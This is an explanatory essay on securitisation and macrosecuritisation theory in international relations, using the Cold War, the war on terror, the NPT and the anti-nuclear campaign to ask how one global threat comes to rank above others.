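# Macrosecuritisation and competing security agendas: how new global priorities rank against anti-nuclear activism and non-proliferation

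## What do securitisation and macrosecuritisation mean?

A programme to protect humanity from one danger may need a technology that another global campaign wants to outlaw. Defending the Earth against asteroids is the clearest example. The political theorist Pavel Dufek writes in *Why a World State is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense* that such a defence would involve, among other changes, destigmatising nuclear weapons, which means weakening the shared judgement that they are illegitimate. Anti-nuclear activists have campaigned to abolish these weapons since 1945.

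Scholars of international relations use the word macrosecuritisation for attempts to persuade people that a threat to something larger than a nation, such as humanity or civilisation, is a top priority that organises other security concerns. The word extends an older term, securitisation.

### Securitisation

In the 1980s many writers wanted to widen the idea of security beyond armies and borders to include welfare, migration and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that if security covers every human need, anything that can hurt a person becomes a security problem, and the word no longer distinguishes some problems from others. He proposed studying instead what people do when they use the word. On this view, saying "security" is a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise or a bet does. An official who calls a development a threat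 to national security is claiming a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

Wæver had in mind only threats serious enough to make all other questions irrelevant if nobody dealt with them. A state that has lost its sovereignty, for example, no longer has a say over its schools or taxes.

Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built a research method on this idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their group became known as the Copenhagen School, after the city's peace research institute. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the book kept the traditional link between security and survival but applied it to five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

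In this model, a securitising actor claims that a threat endangers the survival of a referent object, the thing said to need protection. The actor addresses this claim to an audience and seeks its permission for extraordinary measures, steps that the ordinary rules would forbid. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) also lists the circumstances that help or hinder the claim, and "functional actors", who affect the outcome without being the securitising actor, the threat or the referent object.

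Suppose a town's reservoir is running dry, and the mayor tells the council that the taps will fail in forty days and everyone will have to leave. The mayor is the securitising actor, the drought is the threat, and the referent object is the town as a place where people can live. The mayor asks for the power to close the car washes, take over private wells and skip the usual public hearings. These are the extraordinary measures, and the council is the audience because only it can grant them. A waterline visible from the road and the memory of an earlier drought help the mayor's case. The engineer who publishes the daily water level is a functional actor.

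So far the mayor has only made a securitising move. The council may think forty days is an exaggeration, or suspect that the mayor has other plans for the wells. If the council refuses, the drought remains a matter of ordinary politics and has to compete with roads for money.

The 1998 book gives more than one answer to when a securitising move becomes a securitisation. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, compares the relevant passages. In one, emergency action and rule-breaking are components of any securitisation. In another, somebody must have argued for an existential threat that would legitimise an emergency measure, but nobody has to adopt one. Elsewhere in the book, the audience decides whether an issue has been securitised. Floyd reconciles the passages as a sequence in which an actor makes the move, the issue is securitised when the audience accepts it,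 and the securitisation succeeds if extraordinary measures follow.

Floyd then rejects the scheme. Liberal democracies often meet threats with ordinary laws, and Floyd sees no good reason for scholars to tell officials that such a security policy does not count as securitisation. Floyd's own definition gives the audience no role. Under it, a securitisation succeeds when the relevant people change their behaviour and the securitising actor justifies the change by citing the threat named in the securitising move.

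Floyd is persuasive about ordinary measures, but dropping the audience loses a useful distinction when the threat is to humanity, because people often accept such threats without acting on them. Vuori notes that the language of climate change has grown more apocalyptic while the proposed measures have largely stayed within regular politics. A definition based only on action cannot distinguish this from a case where the audience does not believe in the threat. The Copenhagen School's formal definition, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, also leans towards acceptance, because it rests on the shared understanding that a successful speech act creates. It seems best, then, to call an issue securitised once the audience accepts it as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics, and to ask separately whether anyone took those measures and whether they worked. According to Vuori,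 the United States won very wide acceptance for its war on terror after September 2001, but the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then exposed the limits of its power.

A securitising move is also risky. Wæver describes the speaker as raising the stakes, because someone who declares the survival of the state to be at issue, and fails to persuade the audience, has put general authority at risk to fend off one particular challenge. His example is Eastern Europe, where communist governments had for decades blocked unwelcome change by treating it as a threat to the system's survival. In 1989 this stopped working, and Wæver argues that it failed first inside the ruling elites, where nobody wanted to be the one to issue the call to order.

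The reverse process is desecuritisation, in which an issue returns from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. In the town, this might happen because it rains, or because the council takes back the mayor's powers and deals with the shortage by mending pipes and raising the price of water. Wæver generally preferred this outcome, a preference he summed up as "less security, more politics". He reasoned that security and insecurity are not opposites, because in both cases people face a threat, either with a response to it or without one. People who face no threat do not think about security at all, and Wæver would rather bring about that condition than add more responses.

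For related reasons, he was wary of calling environmental damage a security problem. The label mobilises people, as Buzan had pointed out, but it also leads them to expect the state to defend them against someone's hostile intent, and most environmental harm is unintended. Critics whom Vuori cites reply that desecuritisation is not always the morally better course. Their reply is persuasive, because treating a danger as an ordinary issue does not help when it requires emergency action. An issue can also leave the security agenda simply because another has taken its place, which Lene Hansen calls "replacement" in the typology that Vuori adopts.

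### Macrosecuritisation

In 1995 Wæver held that the concept of security refers to the state, and that "global security" was too unclear a term to be useful. By 2009 he and Buzan had moved well away from that position. Their *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) starts from the Copenhagen School's usual focus on the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. The school had expected this level to be the most active because such groups easily cast each other as threats, while a speaker who appeals on behalf of all humanity struggles to find an audience. Buzan and Wæver ask whether the school had missed something above that level. According to Dalaqua (2013), in *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, two developments prompted the question: the American-led war on terror and the growing visibility of the transnational environmental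 movement.

A macrosecuritisation is a securitisation on behalf of a referent object above the level of the nation or region. It also aims to "incorporate and coordinate multiple lower level securitisations", a phrase Dalaqua quotes. A speech about the fate of mankind that did not try to reorganise other security concerns would therefore not qualify. An attempt that persuades few people can still be a macrosecuritisation, though a weak one, because the definition requires only the aim. Buzan and Wæver proposed four candidates: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. Other scholars have since proposed maritime piracy, drug-resistant microbes and the internet.

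Cases differ along three dimensions. The first is the level of the referent object, which ranges from the individual through the group, the state and the civilisation to the international system and the globe. The second is comprehensiveness, or how far the claim extends across sectors and shapes the securitisations within them. A niche macrosecuritisation covers a small area of policy, a partial one covers more, and an inclusive one may cover nearly all of it. The third is the degree of acceptance among the relevant audiences.

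A macrosecuritisation can rank high on one dimension and low on another. Anti-nuclear campaigners in the Cold War linked the bomb to the environmental damage from nuclear tests and to the danger of superpower war. Because of these links, Dalaqua describes their cause as an inclusive macrosecuritisation. But far fewer people accepted it than accepted the struggle between East and West. Buzan and Wæver concluded that it remained a minority macrosecuritisation, though a durable and in some ways influential one.

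People who speak for everyone must give a reason why everyone should care. Buzan and Wæver sort these reasons into four "universalisms", for which Vuori supplies examples. Inclusive universalism, such as Marxism or Christianity, rests on a belief about the best way for people to live that is open in principle to everyone. Exclusive universalism claims superior rights for one group over the rest of humanity, as Nazism and imperial Japan's pan-Asian doctrine did. Existing-order universalism appeals to threats to institutions that international society already shares, for instance from transnational actors that undermine state sovereignty. Physical-threat universalism appeals to physical dangers to humanity or the planet, such as nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic, and so also covers asteroids.

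Physical-threat universalism is also a claim that somebody makes, even though it looks the least partisan of the four types. E-International Relations makes this point about terrorism, which speakers often call a global threat although some people have much more reason to fear it than others. The same is true of sea-level rise.

Opposition to a weapon does not in itself amount to a macrosecuritisation. Vuori examined speeches by Chinese leaders, documents on deterrence and non-proliferation, and protest in Chinese civil society, looking for the argument that nuclear weapons physically threaten humanity or human civilisation. Vuori did not find it, even though the Chinese government opposes nuclear weapons and calls for their abolition. This result is useful because the concept would explain nothing if it fitted every mention of danger.

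Securitisations seldom stand alone. A set of them linked across levels and policy fields is called a security constellation. Some links connect different policy fields. Drawing on research on European security professionals, Vuori describes how officials carry unease about terrorism over to migration without arguing for the connection. Other links connect a local issue to a global one. The Chinese authorities treated unrest in Xinjiang, in the country's far west, as counter-revolution and separatism until September 2001, when they adopted the language of the war on terror and began to present it as terrorism. The mayor with the dry reservoir could do something similar by describing the drought as one front in a climate emergency. A macrosecuritisation often links the securitisations in a constellation, and a powerful one may also rank them. In the Cold War, the constellation spanned the whole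 international system, and governments recast many lower-level security concerns in terms of East against West.

### How global security differs from national security

Most states have written national security into law, with rules on who may declare an emergency and what powers follow. Very few such rules exist for global emergencies. Vuori observes that when an international body declares a climate emergency, it recognises a threat and stresses its seriousness, but the declaration does not automatically empower any official. He allows that pandemic declarations by the World Health Organization might come to have that effect.

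An appeal to national security openly serves one nation's interest, but it also tends to be unclear who is behind an appeal to global security. In Vuori's view, this anonymity is useful because it can give moral weight to quite parochial interests. A state that openly makes such an appeal is bidding for leadership. Other governments then face a disadvantage whether they accept or refuse, because either answer shows which side they are on.

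A government can often deal with national threats alone or with a few allies, but no single state can halt climate change or rid the world of nuclear weapons. Campaigners against the bomb have at times argued that states should give up some sovereignty to remove the threat. An appeal to national security usually strengthens the state that makes it, whereas macrosecuritisation can work against states. This helps to explain why they might resist it even when they do not dispute the danger.

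The mayor's task looks easier by comparison, because the audience in the room had the legal power to say yes. Someone who speaks for humanity has to persuade both a public that can give only moral support and many governments that have the power to act and answer to their own citizens.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and two nuclear agendas

Nuclear weapons are the subject of two global agendas that are easily confused. The main treaty for non-proliferation, the effort to stop the weapons from spreading, is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon "or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Dalaqua lists the five: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members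 are non-nuclear-weapon states. A country that tested its first device later, as India did in 1974, cannot join as a nuclear-weapon state.

The bargain between the two classes has three parts. The non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, whatever the purpose, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. In return, the treaty affirms its members' right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to share in the technology. Every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, also undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found an obligation to conclude such negotiations as well as pursue them. The treaty sets no deadline, and the five still have their weapons. The treaty and the inspections, export controls and norms that have developed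 around it make up the non-proliferation regime.

The anti-nuclear movement, made up of campaigners and sympathetic states, sees the existence of nuclear weapons as the danger, whoever owns them, and wants them abolished. Non-proliferation policy, by contrast, aims to prevent additional owners and accepts the existing ones. Dalaqua, drawing on Buzan and Wæver, finds that the anti-nuclear claim came mainly from civil society groups opposed to their governments, while the two superpowers backed non-proliferation. Both superpowers genuinely feared that more owners would make the weapons' use more likely, but they also wanted to keep their privileged status and military lead.

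A single policy can serve non-proliferation and set back anti-nuclear activism. When the United States promises to defend Japan or Germany with its nuclear weapons, it gives those countries a reason not to build their own. The promise also gives Washington a standing reason to keep the arsenal that campaigners want to eliminate.

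## How does one global threat come to rank above others?

Threats have no common unit of measurement. *Twenty years of vernacular security research* (Jarvis, Oyawale and Lister, 2025) asks how anyone could rank threats as different as climate change, great power war and domestic violence. Governments still rank threats whenever they decide which ones get money, troops and exemptions from ordinary rules. Macrosecuritisation theory is about this practical kind of ranking, in which one threat ranks above others when policies on the others have to adjust to it. A threat's rank may have little to do with how many people it is likely to kill.

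A powerful macrosecuritisation can arrange narrower securitisations beneath it by several routes, and some of them leave the narrower agendas better off than before.

### How a dominant threat affects other agendas

States usually worry most about their neighbours. Wæver (2017), in *Afterword*, a commentary on Arctic security, describes a regional security complex as a group of units whose securitisations are so entangled that nobody can deal with them separately. Overlay occurs when a larger conflict dominates such a region and determines who fears whom. Buzan and Wæver argued that the superpower struggle overlaid Asia's security complexes, and Vuori sees the results in the region's security arrangements today. Overlay can outlast the conflict that caused it because military equipment remains in place. Wæver observes that American radars at Thule in Greenland and Russian submarines in Arctic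 waters still oblige planners to think through nuclear war, more or less regardless of relations between the two governments.

A dominant threat may also shape how people describe local ones. Dalaqua quotes Buzan and Wæver as saying that powerful macrosecuritisations can "operate as the interpretive framework for other securitisations". In the Cold War, a government facing rebellious peasants could call them communists without having to show from scratch that they were deadly, because much of its audience already believed this of communists everywhere. Vuori counts "communism", "imperialism" and "terrorism" among the watchwords that can absorb national security issues in this way, and notes that a superpower's macrosecuritisation can help actors with few resources of their own. But peasants who wanted land and had no opinion about Moscow would have found it harder to get anyone to discuss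 land once they were labelled communists.

Bundling threats is looser than ranking them. Suppose the mayor with the dry reservoir persuades the council to adopt a drought programme that gives the fire chief a water tanker and the school less leaky plumbing. The drought now links these projects and gives each a better justification, but neither has given way to it. It would outrank the school only if the council cancelled a classroom to pay for a well. Vuori likewise argues that a macrosecuritisation may impose a hierarchy on other securitisations or tie them together without outranking any of them. Even a loose bundle benefits its leader, because the partners expect to cooperate on terms the leader has set.

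In a note to *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver compare their argument with theories of hegemony in which a leading political project must accommodate and assist other projects before they merge with it. On that reading, a threat comes to rank above others partly because it is useful to people who care more about something else.

Links between issues can be vertical or horizontal. A vertical link joins a local issue to a global one, as when the Chinese authorities began to present unrest in Xinjiang as part of worldwide terrorism. An issue's global rank can also raise its rank locally. Climate change hits the Arctic harder than most places, but Wæver doubts that local politics alone would have put it high on the Arctic agenda. He thinks it probably ranks high there because it already ranked high among global security issues. Indigenous organisations have used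 this high ranking to speak more forcefully abroad, and one of them brought a case against the United States before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights over US inaction on climate change.

A horizontal link joins one policy field to another. Wæver adopts the word "cascade" for when a securitisation in one field triggers securitisations by other actors in other fields. Arctic climate change has prompted claims about food supplies and the survival of Indigenous cultures. It has also encouraged talk of a military scramble for minerals and newly open sea lanes, although most of the sober analyses Wæver has seen expect none. Nobody coordinated these claims, and they do not all support one another. Greenland and Nunavut, the two most state-like Inuit polities, can argue for exemption from emission cuts much as developing countries do, while others call on them to defend communities endangered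 by warming.

Of these processes, overlay is the most likely to weaken another agenda. Framing and linking can draw attention to a local concern that nobody outside the region had noticed, and bundling can bring it money. When a scholar calls a threat "dominant", readers can therefore ask whether anyone gave up a competing aim for it or whether many people merely found it convenient to mention.

### The Cold War

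The Cold War involved all of these processes, which makes it the theory's best case. It had two rival macrosecuritisations, since each camp presented the other as a threat to a way of life it thought best for everyone. In an interview with Kot, published as *Barry Buzan*, Buzan describes the conflict as a zero-sum ideological struggle over who would control the world. He also ties it to nuclear weapons, which after 1945 made all-out war between great powers too dangerous to be rational. The rivals fought in other ways, including what Buzan calls half proxy wars, in which one great power fights a client of the other. Vietnam is his example from that period.

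The Cold War frame had limits even at its height. Buzan recalls a third, non-aligned camp during much of the period. According to Vuori, China had amplified the Cold War constellation but did not keep a fixed position in it, and its split with the Soviet Union contradicted many of the constellation's premises. If ideology had determined everyone's friends and enemies, the two largest communist powers should not have become enemies. The Cold War ranked first for most governments most of the time, but older rivalries continued underneath it.

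The East–West conflict declined in rank in two stages. The first was détente, the easing of relations between the blocs. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, revisits Wæver's writing on détente from the late 1980s, when he thought the conflict could be managed but not solved. Wæver reasoned that communist rulers would tolerate change only if they felt secure in their position. By recognising that position, Western governments could give dissidents in Eastern Europe more room, because the rulers would have less cause to invoke security against them. Hansen calls this form of desecuritisation "change through stabilisation". The conflict stays in the background and can return, but more and more dealings between the two sides become merely economic or social. The weakness of this approach is its conservative bias, since it calls for critics of a regime to respect the security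 interests of its rulers.

Buzan and Wæver, whom Dalaqua quotes, call the end of the Cold War "a massive act of macrodesecuritisation" that dissolved the constellation the two rivals had created. A lesser agenda can suffer when a greater one disappears. Dalaqua writes that in the general optimism of the early 1990s, people also became much less afraid of nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers kept them and went on planning around them.

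### The war on terror, and why Indonesia did not adopt it

Five years after the attacks of September 2001, *Will the 'global war on terrorism' be the new Cold War?* (Buzan, 2006) asked whether terrorism had taken the place left vacant by the Cold War. The United States was by far the strongest state, but it could not simply give orders to others. Vuori, following Wæver, calls this situation "uni-multipolarity" and argues that the United States needed a macrosecuritisation to mobilise other states because its own power was not enough.

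The war on terror was a very successful securitising move, and allies, competitors and even some enemies of the United States joined in. China's foreign ministry declared in 2002 that the September 11 attacks had shown security threats to be "multi-faceted and global in scope". Vuori regards China's early participation as opportunistic but finds that the frame became more important over the following decades, as the authorities escalated their campaign in Xinjiang and eventually set up internment camps.

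A claim that the world faces a single global struggle is also easier to sustain when the declared enemy makes it. George W. Bush once called the war on terror a crusade and withdrew the word almost at once, but *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* counts at least five times that Osama bin Laden cited it.

The wars that followed used up much of this support, and revelations about torture and surveillance damaged the United States' reputation even among its allies. The campaign also had no equivalent of détente because, as Hansen points out, no government was going to accept al-Qaeda as a legitimate party with interests of its own. Around 2011, when the war on terror seemed to be receding, Western governments justified the change by saying that Iraq and Afghanistan had become stable enough for local forces to take over.

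Indonesia gives the clearest evidence that a global frame can fail locally. The anthropologist Nils Bubandt compared how the Cold War and war-on-terror macrosecuritisations fared there. His *Vernacular security* (2005) argues that global institutions cannot spread one meaning of security unaltered, because national and local politics change it. Indonesians traditionally spoke of "bad elements" who work against the social order. According to Vuori's summary, this vocabulary stretched easily to cover socialists, and the Cold War frame took hold. The war on terror came after the fall of Suharto, the authoritarian president who left office in 1998. Its advocates also appealed to local traditions and values, but it did not reorganise Indonesian ideas of security as anti-communism had.

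A lack of terrorism cannot explain this. Carnegie (2020), in *Of Social Imaginary and Violence*, notes that Islamist paramilitary groups and terrorist activity multiplied in Indonesia in the early 2000s. Febrica (2010) treats Indonesia and neighbouring Singapore as opposites, since Singapore joined the global campaign although it had suffered no attack, while Indonesia distanced its security policy from that of the United States. American power does not explain it either, because the United States had a Soviet rival when the first frame succeeded in Indonesia and had none when the second did not.

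Bubandt's explanation, which is based on local meanings, fits these facts better. Part of the explanation is probably that most Indonesians are Muslims, so an enemy who claimed to fight for Islam was harder to portray as alien than a communist had been. But the regime changed along with the threat, which weakens the comparison. Suharto's government could promote an official enemy without being contradicted much, and its elected successors could not. Either difference might explain the result, and one country's history is not enough to separate their effects. The case does show that a superpower's backing and a real local danger are not enough to put a global threat first.

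Indonesia does not seem to have suffered much for its choice. Carnegie finds that the dire predictions about militancy there largely did not come true, at least strategically. A government can evidently reject the global framing of a threat and still contain that threat at home.

### How governments respond

Vuori describes several ways a government can respond to someone else's macrosecuritisation. It can adopt the claim, or translate it into its own policies, as China did in Xinjiang. It can also try to change what the claim implies for other states. For instance, a government might agree that terrorism threatens everybody and then insist that foreign military occupation is a form of terrorism.

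A government can also keep the issue on the agenda but treat it in ordinary political terms, which Vuori calls macropoliticisation. China handles climate change this way. Environmental concerns have risen high on its agenda, but more as a matter of international politics than of national security. Finally, a government can try to take the issue off the security agenda, which is called macrodesecuritisation. Chinese officials do this when they accuse other countries of a "Cold War mentality". Vuori sees a practical motive in a rising power's wish not to become the organising threat of the next era.

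A government may alarm its neighbours by adopting the claim or damage its reputation by rejecting it. Partial acceptance is less safe than it looks, because, as Vuori notes, agreeing about the threat tends to shape a state's policies even when the state rejects the particular measures that the leading state proposes.

Governments sometimes act before an issue has been securitised. In 2008 the five coastal states of the Arctic Ocean agreed in the Ilulissat Declaration to settle territorial claims through international law and geological evidence. Wæver accepts that this was pre-emptive desecuritisation and credits the Danish foreign minister, Per Stig Møller, among others, with foreseeing the danger. Rivalry between the states became less threatening, but disputes between the states and the region's Indigenous peoples grew more intense.

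That outcome resembles replacement, Hansen's term for the exchange of one security issue for another. One of the studies Hansen draws on found that Turkey stopped treating its relations with Syria and Iran as security problems while northern Iraq was becoming one. Most scholars would grant that such exchanges occur, but they disagree about whether they have to. Andreas Behnke argues that they do, drawing on the German jurist Carl Schmitt's view that a political community cannot exist without an enemy. In Behnke's account, when one threat no longer stirs people, a more powerful image will take its place.

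Hansen also describes a form of desecuritisation that she calls rearticulation, in which the parties resolve an issue and nothing replaces it. Denmark and Germany fought two wars over their borderland in the nineteenth century. A referendum in 1920 and decades of minority policy turned the border into an ordinary administrative matter, and the minorities on either side did not find a new threat to their identity. Behnke could correctly answer that the two nations found enemies elsewhere. But the thesis would then be only that someone somewhere will fear something, which does not help predict which threat will rank first or when. Hansen does not judge between the positions because she thinks evidence cannot settle claims about what politics fundamentally is.

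At the global level, one dominant threat does not seem to replace another automatically. According to Hansen, the war on terror is the only macrosecuritisation that might count as the Cold War's successor, and it began about a decade after the Cold War ended. In the interview with Kot, Buzan says that a second cold war is under way, but without two blocs or rival universal creeds. In his view, the great powers defend their own spheres, and no one wants to take responsibility for the world. Buzan regards securitisation as a constant of social life, found in families and corporations as well as states. If his account of the present is right, macrosecuritisation is not constant, and there can be periods when no global threat ranks above the others.

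### Four agendas compared

The table classifies Buzan and Wæver's four candidates by referent object, comprehensiveness and acceptance. "Stated" marks a classification that Dalaqua or Vuori attributes to Buzan and Wæver. "Inferred" marks one that follows from descriptions of the case, including Dalaqua's own judgement that the anti-nuclear claim was inclusive. The stated classifications date from 2009.

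| Agenda | Referent object | Comprehensiveness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War | A civilisation or way of life, one for each camp (inferred) | Inclusive: most regions and policy fields (inferred) | The dominant pattern of its time (stated) |
| Anti-nuclear | Humanity (stated) | Inclusive: war, weapons tests and the environment (inferred) | A durable minority (stated) |
| Climate change | Humanity or the planet (inferred) | Potentially inclusive: food, identity, territory and more (inferred) | Wide as a political issue, limited as a security one (stated) |
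| War on terror | Civilisation and the international order (inferred) | Partial: mainly military force, policing and migration (inferred) | Very wide after 2001, then declining (inferred) |

Buzan and Wæver concede in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* that nobody can strictly measure the three dimensions, though they think careful reasoning can still place a case on each. The placements are rough, and another reader might well call the war on terror inclusive. Despite this uncertainty, a bigger referent object evidently does not bring a higher rank, because anti-nuclear campaigners spoke for all of humanity and each Cold War camp for only a part of it, yet the Cold War ranked higher. A wide range of connected issues does not bring a higher rank either, since both agendas had one. The two agendas differ most in acceptance, above all by governments. But a threat that most governments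 accept as the most urgent almost by definition ranks first, so acceptance does little to explain the ranking.

### Does the theory explain rank or only describe it?

One criticism of the theory is that it sets no threshold. Dalaqua notes that Buzan and Wæver avoid firm standards for deciding whether a macrosecuritisation is in place. The 1998 book likewise required a threat salient enough to have "substantial political effects" without saying what counted as substantial or which audience mattered. Dalaqua allows that the vagueness may be deliberate, because the answers vary from case to case and rigid criteria might make the framework unusable. But the vagueness has also led scholars to mean quite different things by "success".

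Vuori removes some of the confusion by distinguishing persuasion from a change in an issue's status. A movement's leader may convince thousands of people that a danger is deadly without gaining any power to act on it. Vuori also treats success as a matter of degree, since no political speech convinces everyone. This makes the concept easier to use, but leaves open how much acceptance a threat needs before other threats are organised around it.

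The other complaint is that the reasoning is circular, because it uses the effect it is meant to explain as evidence for the cause. For example, a scholar might say that governments treated local revolts in the 1960s as episodes of the Cold War because the Cold War was a powerful macrosecuritisation, and then cite how governments treated those revolts as evidence that it was powerful.

Buzan and Wæver accept the method behind this complaint. According to Dalaqua, they recommend observing the power of a securitisation indirectly, through its impact on security constellations. Defenders can add that the theory never promised causal laws. Guzzini, Balzacq and colleagues, including Wæver, discussed its standing in the forum *What kind of theory* (2015). Vuori reports that Wæver objects there to a scheme in which certain conditions produce securitisation, which then produces defined effects. States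 can take security measures without any securitising speech, and such speech can succeed without measures following. For Wæver, the theory identifies a change in what people accept that an actor may do.

This reply is sound as far as description goes. Buzan and Wæver's method supports the claim that the Cold War structured more of world politics than the anti-nuclear campaign did. But the method infers a macrosecuritisation's strength from its effects, so it cannot explain those effects without separate evidence of that strength.

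Timing and comparison provide some independent evidence of a frame's effect. The Chinese authorities changed their vocabulary for Xinjiang just when the American frame arrived, which is good evidence that the frame caused the change. In Indonesia, the frame had a powerful sponsor and a real local threat but did not have this effect, so the theory can at least be used to identify a failure. Predicting this failure, however, would have required Bubandt's knowledge of Indonesian ideas about security.

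Visible effects can also mislead. Wæver points out that a securitisation may matter even when nobody attempts it, because other actors guess where a government's red lines are and avoid crossing them. The threat then shapes everyone's conduct but leaves almost no trace in speeches, so an analyst who judges its power by what people say would underestimate it.

There is thus stronger evidence that global threats are used to frame and bundle other concerns than that they outrank them. The Chinese authorities used the language of the war on terror to make their existing policy of suppressing separatism in Xinjiang seem more legitimate, and they did not demote any concern of their own to do so. Proof that one threat outranks another requires cases in which a government could not address both and gave one up, as the United States did in the 1980s when it tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme for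 the sake of the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

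## How have anti-nuclear activism and non-proliferation fared as global priorities?

During the Cold War, most governments gave low priority to the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, while non-proliferation became one of the few security aims that the United States and the Soviet Union shared. Both agendas start from the fear that someone will use a nuclear weapon, but nuclear-armed governments have worried much more readily about others' weapons than about their own.

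### One fear, two remedies

The anti-nuclear movement began among scientists who had helped to build the bomb. In 1953 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine some of them had founded, warned that the great masses of civilised mankind would have "no place to hide". Vuori notes that some early campaigners proposed world government as a remedy on the same scale.

Non-proliferation demands much less of the states that already have nuclear weapons than elimination does. Dalaqua, following Buzan and Wæver, therefore judges the Cold War securitisation of these weapons separately on each aim. It did fairly well as an effort to stop their spread, since governments accepted the threat and built the NPT and other controls to meet it, but it failed to eliminate them.

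The spread of nuclear weapons has also justified measures outside normal politics. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, the United Nations Security Council declared the test a clear threat to international peace and security and imposed sanctions, with China voting in favour. Vuori calls such wording a textbook example of how the UN securitises an issue. The Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are also the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The Council therefore cannot act against any of these five without that country's consent, although it can punish other states that acquire nuclear weapons.

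This arrangement protects the status of the five, and governments outside the group noticed early. In 1966 the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper described the planned treaty as part of a "joint anti-China conspiracy" by the superpowers. By the time China joined as a nuclear-weapon state in 1992, its objections to the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states had faded. India, which could not have joined as a nuclear-weapon state, has stayed out.

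Four countries beyond the original five now have nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, are widely believed to have them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s. It is hard to establish how much of the difference is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because many of its members never tried to build a bomb. Even so, non-proliferation has a more defensible record than abolition.

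### The campaign for a Nuclear Weapons Convention

In 1996, the International Court of Justice found a duty to conclude disarmament negotiations. No government had a treaty ready to negotiate, so associations of lawyers, engineers and physicians wrote one. Their model Nuclear Weapons Convention would have banned the development, testing, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of nuclear weapons and set out how to eliminate them. Costa Rica had the UN circulate the draft to its members in 1997, and did so again with Malaysia in 2007.

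Dalaqua studied how campaigners argued for this treaty, and to whom, using four settings for a securitising move borrowed from the security scholar Mark Salter. Campaigners had lost ground in the popular setting, where crowds had shrunk since the 1980s and news coverage focused more on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea than on existing arsenals. In the technocratic setting, the UN's disarmament bodies barely admitted them. In the scientific setting, many scientists supported abolition, but others wanted larger budgets to keep the arsenals safe and reliable. The elite setting mattered most because only diplomats and political leaders could open negotiations.

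Dalaqua collected the statements that campaigning groups made at three NPT review conferences and six preparatory meetings between 2000 and 2010. Dalaqua also collected recordings of some sessions, working papers on the convention and the two versions of the draft that the UN had circulated, then analysed who was speaking to whom, which arguments and comparisons the speakers used, and how events outside the meetings affected them.

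The argument hardly changed in ten years. Speakers presented themselves as the voice of the people before an audience of states. They said that nuclear weapons threatened the survival of humankind, that time was short and that only abolition would remove the danger. One speaker said in 2009 that "going down to three zeros, as in 1000, is not enough". They also cited the cost of the arsenals and the legal duty to disarm, and attacked deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening retaliation, as an illusion of security.

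Their tone grew more alarmed after the 2005 review conference ended without agreed recommendations. From 2007 the speakers also said that the political moment was favourable, and they had some reason to think so. That January four former American officials, including Henry Kissinger, had called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world free of nuclear weapons. President Obama adopted the goal in a speech in Prague in 2009. At the 2010 review conference 28 countries mentioned the proposed convention, and the final document was the first from a review conference to acknowledge the efforts to start negotiations on it.

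Negotiations did not follow. Dalaqua concludes that the campaign failed to get the measure it wanted, but that alarm gave groups without armies "a loud voice in international military affairs". The failure is beyond dispute, but the claim about a loud voice may be generous. The three-hour sessions set aside for campaigners usually ended with no time for discussion, and a collection of their own speeches cannot show what the diplomats thought of them. The statements by the 28 countries are better evidence, but they came after Kissinger and Obama had made the subject respectable. Dalaqua also accepts that securitisation theory cannot establish what influence the movement had on nuclear decisions.

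It is also doubtful that the new supporters had accepted the campaigners' view of the threat. Mulas (2016), in *Strategies of Disarmament*, examined the civil society groups at the 2015 review conference and found two camps that both spoke of disarmament. Abolitionists feared all nuclear weapons, while reductionists mainly feared their spread to unreliable actors and wanted the existing powers to disarm step by step. Mulas argues that the reductionists still think within the system of deterrence and unwittingly help to maintain it. Obama's Prague speech fits the description of the reductionists quite well. He said that the threat of global nuclear war had gone down but the risk of a nuclear attack had gone up, which is a reason to worry about new owners. A president could thus endorse the abolitionists' goal for non-proliferation reasons.

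### The Doomsday Clock

The movement's most familiar securitising move is the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin* has published since 1947. Midnight stands for catastrophe, and the hands show how close to it the editors, and later a board of experts, have judged the world to be. In a 2010 article, Vuori treated the clock as a visualisation of securitising moves on behalf of a global referent object.

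In Dalaqua's account, a securitising argument has to establish a deadly threat, a point of no return and a way out. The Doomsday Clock conveys the first two at a glance, in any language, and newspapers can report each change as an event, which helps to explain its appeal. The *Bulletin* has to explain the way out in an accompanying statement that far fewer people read.

The Doomsday Clock can also show that danger has eased, which is unusual for a device meant to alarm. In 1991, with the Cold War over and the superpowers cutting their arsenals, the *Bulletin* moved the hands back to seventeen minutes to midnight, the furthest they have ever been.

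In January 2026 the *Bulletin* set the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than at any time in the Cold War. The setting is a judgement, not a measured probability. The board has counted climate change since 2007 and now also considers biological threats and new technologies, so a change in the setting does not by itself show which danger caused it. It is also hard to keep an audience alarmed for almost eighty years by a deadline that has not arrived. The clock has made the danger of nuclear war widely known, but, as Vuori writes of the wider campaign, the leaders of the nuclear states were never convinced enough to give up their weapons.

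### The humanitarian initiative and the 2017 treaty

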